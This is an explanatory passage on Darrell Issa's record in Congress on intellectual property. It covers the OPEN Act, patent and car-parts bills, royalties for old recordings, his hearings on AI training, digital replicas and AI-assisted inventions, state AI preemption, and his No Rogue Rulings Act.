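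Suppose a film studio finds its movies on a foreign site that charges Americans in dollars. Under the Senate text, the U.S. Congress' *Online Protection and Enforcement of Digital Trade Act* (2011), the case would go like this:

1. The studio files a sworn complaint with the ITC and notifies the holder of the site's domain name. It also names the payment and advertising firms that serve the site, and those firms may join the case.
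2. The ITC checks that the site qualifies. Its owner, its operator and the companies that issued its address must all be outside the United States. An address ending in .com would fail this test, because an American company runs .com, and the ITC would refer the case to the attorney general. The site must also have little use apart from deliberate infringement, and one that promptly removes material after complaints is exempt.
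3. The ITC decides whether the site has broken the law and, if so, can order it to stop. In urgent cases its chairman can issue a temporary order first, and may make the studio post a bond that goes to the site if the accusation proves wrong.
4. The president has 60 days to overturn the decision on policy grounds.
5. With the ITC's permission, the studio serves the order on the payment and advertising firms. Payment firms must take reasonable steps to stop American customers' payments to the site. Advertising firms must stop serving ads there if they share the revenue with its operator.

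Internet providers and search engines would have had no duties. Americans could still have visited the site, but it would have lost most of its American income. Lofgren told the Judiciary Committee that every site on the film industry's list of notorious offenders either carried ads or took payments, which suggests the approach could have hurt them. It would have worked less well against sites that could switch to foreign advertisers.

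Film and music groups wanted to stay in the federal courts. They argued that the ITC was too slow, since its investigations often take more than a year, and too expensive for independent filmmakers and songwriters, who would need trade lawyers in Washington. They also disliked letting payment and advertising firms intervene in cases against sites that earned those firms money.

Issa replied that the ITC already handled complicated IP cases over physical imports and could do the same for digital ones. He said the bill "delivers stronger intellectual property rights for American artists and innovators", according to Next TV's *Issa Introduces OPEN Act*. The bill allowed electronic filings and hearings to keep costs down, and it set a normal deadline of 30 days for deciding on a preliminary order. These provisions addressed the complaint about speed better than the one about cost, because a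 songwriter would still have needed a lawyer and perhaps a bond.

Google and Facebook preferred the OPEN Act to SOPA, according to OnTheIssues. The House version had 25 cosponsors, and ProPublica's *H.R.3782* lists 17 of them as Democrats. The bill went to two committees, and neither acted on it.

### A bill the public could edit

In December 2011, Issa and Wyden published a draft of the OPEN Act on keepthewebopen.com. The site ran on Madison, software that Issa's staff had developed. Visitors could comment on a particular passage, propose different wording, and see what others had suggested.

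Issa put SOPA itself on the site on the first morning of the committee debate and promised to post his own amendments. *Zoe at Judiciary Committee markup of SOPA* (2011), from Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office, directed people to the site to watch the session and comment on the bill. The suggestions had no official standing, and the two sponsors still decided what went into their text. The site probably drew mostly people who already disliked SOPA. But it let the public comment on a bill line by line while Congress was still working on it, which House committees did not normally offer. Issa later helped found the OpenGov Foundation, a nonprofit that continued to develop the software.

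### The Research Works Act

On 16 December 2011, the second day of the SOPA debate, Issa and Carolyn Maloney, a New York Democrat, introduced the Research Works Act, H.R. 3699. KEI, a group that campaigns for access to knowledge, called it "anti-open access legislation" in its notice *2012* (2012).

Since 2008 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had required scientists to submit the final manuscript of any journal article based on its grants to a public archive, which made it free to read within twelve months of publication. H.R. 3699 would have barred federal agencies from having such a rule unless the publisher agreed. The bill covered articles on federally funded research to which a private publisher had contributed, for example by arranging peer review (checks by other experts before publication).

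The Association of American Publishers supported the bill. Publishers argued that taxpayers had paid for the research but not for the article. They said journals spent money on organizing peer review, editing and distribution, and that free copies threatened the subscriptions that covered those costs. Scientists answered that publishers didn't pay them to write the articles or review each other's work, and that their universities then had to buy the journals.

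The bill added to existing anger over journal prices. In January 2012 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers announced a boycott of Elsevier, a large journal publisher that backed the bill. Thousands of researchers signed a public pledge not to publish in, review for or edit its journals. On 27 February Elsevier withdrew its support, and Issa and Maloney abandoned the bill the same day. They said that open-access publishing appeared to be the future and that Americans deserved access to research they had paid for, a position close to that of their opponents. A year later the Obama administration told the other large research agencies to adopt public-access plans.

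The bill seems inconsistent with Issa's campaign for an open internet. He may have seen both as resistance to government demands on private companies, since SOPA would have made internet companies block sites and the NIH rule made publishers' articles free. The comparison is weak, though, because the NIH rule applied to scientists who chose to accept public money.

### Patent judges and patent suits

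Issa had more success with patents. Federal courts normally assign cases to judges at random, and many judges rarely see a patent case. Appeals judges often overturned trial judges' readings of patent claims, as they had in DEI's case against Code-Alarm. With Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, Issa proposed a ten-year pilot program in which judges could volunteer for patent cases. The court would still assign each case at random, but a judge who had not volunteered could decline it, and the court would then reassign it at random to one who had.

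The House passed versions of the bill in three successive Congresses before the Senate agreed, and Obama signed H.R. 628 on 4 January 2011. Fourteen court districts joined the program it created. The program gave more patent cases to judges who wanted them, but it did not stop plaintiffs from choosing a favorable district. The Eastern District of Texas, one of the fourteen, remained the favorite of "patent trolls", companies that make no products and earn their money by suing over patents.

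Issa was also an original cosponsor of Smith's House bill for the America Invents Act, the main patent reform of 2011. The law gives a patent to the first inventor to file for it, whereas the old system favored the first to invent. It also created cheaper ways to challenge a patent at the Patent Office instead of in court. During the SOPA debate, Issa cited the act to Smith as a model for how to write a law, with repeated hearings in every Congress.

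One of these new procedures was temporary and applied only to patents on business methods in finance. In July 2013 Issa and Judy Chu, a California Democrat, introduced H.R. 2766 to make it permanent and extend it to other industries. Companies including IBM and Microsoft opposed the idea, fearing that it would weaken software patents, and the bill did not pass. Issa also supported the Innovation Act, H.R. 3309, which would have made plaintiffs explain their claims in more detail and usually made the loser pay the winner's legal fees. The House passed it by 325 to 91 on 5 December 2013, but the Senate dropped its own version the following May. A new version in 2015, with Issa as a cosponsor, never came to a House vote.

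### Fenders and headlights

In February 2012 Issa and Lofgren introduced the PARTS Act (H.R. 3889), a bill on car repair parts. Carmakers hold design patents on the shape of visible parts such as fenders, hoods and headlights. A replacement fender has to match the original, so other companies can hardly design around the patent. In 2007 Ford had persuaded the International Trade Commission to bar imported copies of parts for its F-150 pickup.

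Design patents then lasted fourteen years. Under the bill, a carmaker could enforce one against sellers of replacement parts for only the first 30 months after the part went on sale, but against rival carmakers for the full term. Insurers and independent parts makers supported the change because competition would make repairs cheaper. Carmakers replied that it would reduce the return on their design work and let in lower-quality parts.

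Issa had made his fortune selling car parts in competition with carmakers, though he also held design patents. He reintroduced the bill in 2013, 2015 and 2017, and in 2021 and 2023 as the SMART Act, but the House has never passed it.

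## What did he do as chairman of the IP subcommittee, before and after his break from Congress?

House Republicans limit a member to six years as their leader on a committee, so Issa gave up the Oversight chair in January 2015 and took over the IP subcommittee. The House Judiciary Committee's *The Subcommittee on Courts, Intellectual Property, Artificial Intelligence, and the Internet* lists the subcommittee's subjects as copyright, patents, trademarks, information technology, the running of the federal courts, their rules of procedure and evidence, and judicial ethics. The subcommittee therefore deals with both songwriters' royalties and judges' power to block presidential orders.

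### Royalties for old recordings

A record involves two copyrights, one in the song and one in the recording. Federal copyright began to cover recordings on 15 February 1972, but at first only those made from that date on. When an internet or satellite radio service played Aretha Franklin's 1967 recording of "Respect", federal law required it to pay for Otis Redding's song but not for Franklin's performance. Protection for older recordings depended on state law, which varied. Two members of the Turtles, a 1960s band, sued the satellite broadcaster Sirius XM in several states, and New York's highest court ruled against them in December 2016.

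In July 2017 Issa and Jerrold Nadler, a New York Democrat, introduced the CLASSICS Act, which would have made digital services pay for recordings from before 1972 as they did for newer ones. Libraries and public-interest groups objected to the length of the new right, which would have lasted until 2067 even for records from the 1920s. Those records could have earned royalties for more than 140 years. Ron Wyden, Issa's partner on the OPEN Act, proposed giving old recordings an ordinary federal copyright of 95 years instead.

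The House added Issa's bill to a larger music licensing package, the Music Modernization Act, which it passed 415 to 0 in April 2018. Senate negotiators then shortened the terms for the oldest recordings and allowed noncommercial use of those that nobody was selling. President Trump signed the law on 11 October 2018. Half of the royalty goes to the recording's owner, usually a record label, and the rest to the performers. Recordings from before 1923 lost protection at the start of 2022, while those from 1957 onward keep it until February 2067.

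The law did nothing about AM and FM stations, which pay songwriters but not performers. Issa has backed several bills to change that. The Judiciary Committee approved one in December 2022, but the full House never voted on it, and he introduced another in 2025.

### Out of Congress and back

Issa was already preparing to leave Congress when Trump signed the music law. In 2016 he had beaten Doug Applegate, a retired Marine colonel, by about 1,600 votes out of 310,000, two years after winning by 20 points. Protesters gathered every week outside his Vista office, and in January 2018 he announced that he would not run again. Mike Levin, a Democrat, won the seat.

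In September 2018 Trump nominated him to lead the US Trade and Development Agency, which helps American companies win infrastructure business in developing countries. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee waited a year to hold a hearing, then ended it early after the committee's senior Democrat, Robert Menendez, raised concerns about material in Issa's FBI background file. The Senate never voted on the nomination.

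A week after that hearing, Issa entered the race for the 50th district, next to his old one. Its Republican congressman, Duncan Hunter, was under indictment and soon pleaded guilty to misusing campaign money. Issa came second in the March 2020 primary and beat the Democrat, Ammar Campa-Najjar, by nearly 30,000 votes in November. When Republicans regained the House in January 2023, he became chairman of the IP subcommittee again.

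### Should AI companies pay for what they train on?

Issa held his first hearing on AI and copyright on 17 May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's public release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had briefed members the day before. Issa read out a statement that he described as written partly by ChatGPT and partly by staff, and entered into the record another written entirely by a machine.

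Generative AI systems learn from enormous collections of text, images and music. One witness, the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch, said that large language models trained on roughly a trillion words and that much of the data, perhaps most, was under copyright. Developers mostly had not asked permission, relying instead on fair use, a rule that allows some unlicensed copying. Courts decide fair use case by case, based on factors such as the purpose of the copying and the harm to the market for the original.

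In the House Judiciary Committee transcript *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2023), Issa said that AI needed far more data than existed outside copyright. He said that Spain was moving toward a very restrictive rule and that Japan treated all training material as free to use, and he predicted that Congress would settle somewhere between them.

Sy Damle, a former general counsel of the Copyright Office, defended the developers. He compared training to human learning, saying that a model picks up statistical facts about works without recording their copyrightable content. He said a model needs billions of works, though, where a person might need three or four books. Issa replied that students normally pay for their textbooks, and asked why being "a bad student" should make the material free. Damle said that payment was a different question.

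Issa's comparison exposed a gap in Damle's argument, but it gives creators only limited support. Callison-Burch pointed out that his students learn a lot from web pages they don't pay for. A student who buys a textbook also pays only for one copy, whereas the creators at the hearing wanted developers to license their work for training. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco drew a distinction similar to the textbook comparison, ruling that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, could train on books it had bought but had no right to build a library of pirated ones. The company settled for $1.5 billion.

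CQ's *House Judiciary Subcommittee on Courts, Intellectual Property and the Internet Holds Hearing* (2023) records the creators' demands. Ashley Irwin, president of the Society of Composers and Lyricists, asked for "consent, credit, and compensation". Jeffrey Sedlik, a photographer, said stock-photo agencies already sold licenses for AI training, so developers who copied without paying were destroying an existing market. Hank Johnson of Georgia, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he was "hard pressed to understand" how a system built almost entirely on other people's work could owe them nothing.

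In closing, Issa suggested that when nobody could trace a model's output to a particular artist, the use of the material should still benefit "the copyright industry as a whole." This would resemble how radio stations pay collecting societies, which divide the money among their members. Creators would be paid, but without their consent and probably without credit. Damle had already objected that any collective license would have to cover far more works than any similar scheme in American law. Issa does not appear to have introduced a bill to create such a license.

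Congress has left the courts to decide whether training AI on copyrighted material is lawful, which is also what the White House wants. In its March 2026 framework, the administration said such training is lawful and advised Congress to stay out of the dispute, according to Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026). *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reported in late November that the law remained unsettled.

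### Voices and faces

Issa held the second AI hearing in Los Angeles in February 2024. The House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* lists four witnesses: country singer Lainey Wilson, Recording Academy head Harvey Mason, Chris Mohr of the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA), and law professor Jennifer Rothman. The hearing covered digital replicas, computer-made copies of a real person's voice or appearance. Copyright does not protect a voice or a face, and state laws on the commercial use of a person's identity differ widely.

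Issa responded with the Preventing Abuse of Digital Replicas Act (PADRA), which would have added a claim over digital replicas to the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law that already lets people sue over false endorsements. According to East County Magazine's *Rep. Issa Introduces Bill to Stop Misuse of AI-Generated Digital Replicas* (2024), he wanted to stop unauthorized commercial uses that mislead consumers, and Wilson and the actor Tom Hanks were among those already impersonated.

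Rothman (2024), in *House Introduces Its Companion Version of NO FAKES Act*, called PADRA narrower and more targeted than its main rival, the NO FAKES Act, which would create a new federal right in a person's voice and likeness. An actor whose replica appeared in an unauthorized film could probably sue under NO FAKES even if nobody mistook it for the real actor, but would have a harder time under PADRA, a law against misleading consumers. PADRA's narrowness also made it less of a threat to parody and news.

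Issa introduced the *Preventing Abuse of Digital Replicas Act* (PADRA) on 20 December 2024 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024). The magazine said he had introduced it in August, but he was still circulating a draft then. The bill died when that Congress ended, two weeks after he introduced it. In September 2025, Issa said that PADRA had support from both parties and that he hoped to move it forward.

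By the following summer he supported the broader bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved NO FAKES unanimously in June 2026, though the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported that some senators wanted more protection for free speech. At a hearing on 30 June, Sean Astin, the president of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, said that performers had almost no way to protect themselves. Mohr returned to argue that the bill would leave too many state laws in place and make it too hard to restore material that a website had removed by mistake. Issa concluded that "NO FAKES is going to move under my watch", according to IPWatchdog's *House IP Subcommittee, Witnesses Urge Action on Site Blocking Mechanism, NO FAKES* (2026). The House committee had not yet taken up its version, and the bill will expire if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027.

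### Inventions made with AI

The third hearing, on 10 April 2024, dealt with patents and copyright for work people produce with AI. American law requires a human inventor. Two months earlier the Patent Office had issued guidance that a person must contribute significantly to an AI-assisted invention. Witnesses discussed how much human involvement should be enough, and Crowell & Moring's *Navigating the AI Intellectual Property Maze* (2024) concluded that the threshold needed clarifying.

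Issa's written questions afterwards concerned industries where the costly work comes after the initial discovery. A drug company, for example, might use AI to find a promising molecule and then spend years testing it. Issa asked a witness from CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, how to answer people who feared that restricting patents on AI-assisted work would stop companies in these industries from recovering their investment (CCIA, 2024).

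At the 2023 hearing he had worried about the opposite problem, that someone could have a computer generate trillions of songs, designs or inventions, claim rights in all of them, and sue anybody who later came up with something similar. He wanted to limit computer-generated applications that "serve only to limit" what people can create. Together, his remarks suggest that he would protect AI-assisted inventions that somebody means to develop, but not mass-produced claims. The human-inventor requirement already rules out many of these claims. In November 2025 the Patent Office replaced its guidance with a simpler version that keeps that requirement and treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment.

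### The task force

Issa also served on an AI task force that House leaders set up in February 2024, with 12 members from each party. Two Californians, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, led it. The task force's report that December made more than 80 recommendations but was cautious on IP, noting that many disputes were already in court and that it was unclear whether some needed new legislation. It advised Congress to clarify IP law and to counter the growing harm from deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people.

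### One national rule

In January 2025 the subcommittee added artificial intelligence to its title. The subcommittee's list of subjects does not include AI separately, so the change probably strengthened Issa's claim to handle AI bills without giving him much new authority. Other House committees also work on AI.

That May, Issa voted for a Republican budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. On 18 September he held a hearing called "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" He warned that about a thousand state bills would create a "patchwork" that companies could not plan around. He said that America innovates, China duplicates and Europe regulates, and that his own state, California, was now rivaling Europe.

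The House Judiciary Committee's transcript, *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), contains a better argument than that slogan. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, distinguished between developing AI and using it. A state can regulate AI in its own schools and hospitals without much effect elsewhere. But a company cannot afford to train a separate leading model for each state, so one large state's rules on training would in practice bind the whole country.

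Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, called broad preemption (overriding state law) "reckless". He said that states had written the first rules on data breaches and website privacy while Congress did nothing, and that nobody could yet foresee all the harms from AI. Johnson feared that a ban would also eliminate common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, such as liability for negligence. Megan Garcia, who attended the hearing, was suing the chatbot company Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and Johnson wanted to be sure that cases like hers could continue. Jamie Raskin, the full committee's senior Democrat, objected to removing state laws with nothing to replace them. Lieu was more sympathetic to the industry and asked how a company could comply if 17 states each set different tests for the same model.

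Issa conceded a good deal, taking a much narrower position than the ban he had voted for four months earlier. He told Zoe Lofgren that he completely agreed that Congress needed to act, and that preempting "without a solution" would not be well received. At the end he asked the witnesses to confirm that a federal law could leave common-law claims and product liability to the states, and promised the bereaved parents in the room that no new law should block their lawsuits. He still wanted the federal government to set the rules on what AI systems may take in, particularly on patents and copyright.

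Issa said at the start of the hearing that it might be the last before the subcommittee took up several AI bills. The most prominent House proposal came from outside the subcommittee. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The draft doesn't address copyright in AI training, which IAPP's *A view from DC* called a major omission.

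### Piracy again

Issa's subcommittee also returned to the issue of foreign piracy sites, the target of SOPA. In January 2025 Lofgren, who had opposed SOPA with him, introduced H.R. 791, which would let copyright owners ask a federal court for orders blocking foreign sites that infringe on a large scale. At the June 2026 hearing, Chris Floyd of the film company Amblin said that blocking had cut traffic to the targeted sites by 70 percent in Portugal.

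Issa asked whether Congress should let the International Trade Commission enforce site blocking. His OPEN Act had also relied on the commission, but in a 2015 case about digital models of teeth, an appeals court ruled that the commission's power over imported "articles" does not cover electronic data, so Congress would have to change the law first.

On 23 September 2026, the Office of Rep. Darrell Issa (2026) announced that he had introduced the American Copyright Protection Act, H.R. 10364, which targets foreign websites that distribute stolen content. With little more than three months left in that Congress, the bill was unlikely to become law unless leaders attached it to a larger one.

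Another of his copyright bills, the Pro Codes Act, came closer to passing. It would let private organizations that write building and safety codes keep their copyright after governments adopt the codes as law, provided the organizations post them online for anyone to read for free. Opponents say nobody should own the law. In July 2024 a majority of the House voted for the bill, but it narrowly failed because it was brought up under a fast-track procedure that requires two-thirds. Issa's subcommittee held another hearing on the idea in April 2026.

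### Limiting injunctions

Issa's main bill on the courts was the No Rogue Rulings Act, H.R. 1526, which he introduced in February 2025. A federal trial judge who finds a government policy unlawful can issue an injunction, an order to stop enforcing it. A nationwide injunction protects everyone the policy affects, including people who never sued. At the time, judges were issuing many nationwide injunctions against Trump's executive orders.

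The bill would have limited a trial judge's injunction to the parties in the case. If states from different judicial regions sued together, a panel of three judges could grant a wider one. Democrats argued that the president could then keep enforcing an illegal order against anyone who had not sued. They also pointed out that Republicans had welcomed nationwide injunctions against President Biden. The House passed the bill 219 to 213 on 9 April 2025, with one Republican voting against it, but it stalled in the Senate.

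The Supreme Court soon did most of what Issa wanted. In *Trump v. CASA*, on 27 June 2025, it held that trial judges probably lack the power to grant relief broader than the plaintiffs need. The ruling left class actions available, in which a few people sue on behalf of a large group. Opponents of Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship quickly used one to get the order blocked again.

### Losing the district

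Issa moved to the 48th district in 2023 after redistricting. In November 2025, California voters responded to Republican redistricting elsewhere by approving Proposition 50, which gave Democrats a chance at up to five more House seats and turned Issa's safe seat into one that leaned Democratic. That December he briefly considered running in Texas but decided against it, CalMatters reported.

On 6 March 2026, Issa announced that he would not seek re-election and endorsed Jim Desmond, a Republican San Diego County supervisor. He said that after a quarter century in business and another in Congress, it was "the right time for a new chapter and new challenges." He did not blame the new map, but he had been a candidate until Desmond filed to run in the district.

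Marni von Wilpert, a Democrat on the San Diego city council, won the seat in November. The subcommittee will get a new chairman after the new House convenes in January 2027. Johnson has been its senior Democrat throughout Issa's second chairmanship.
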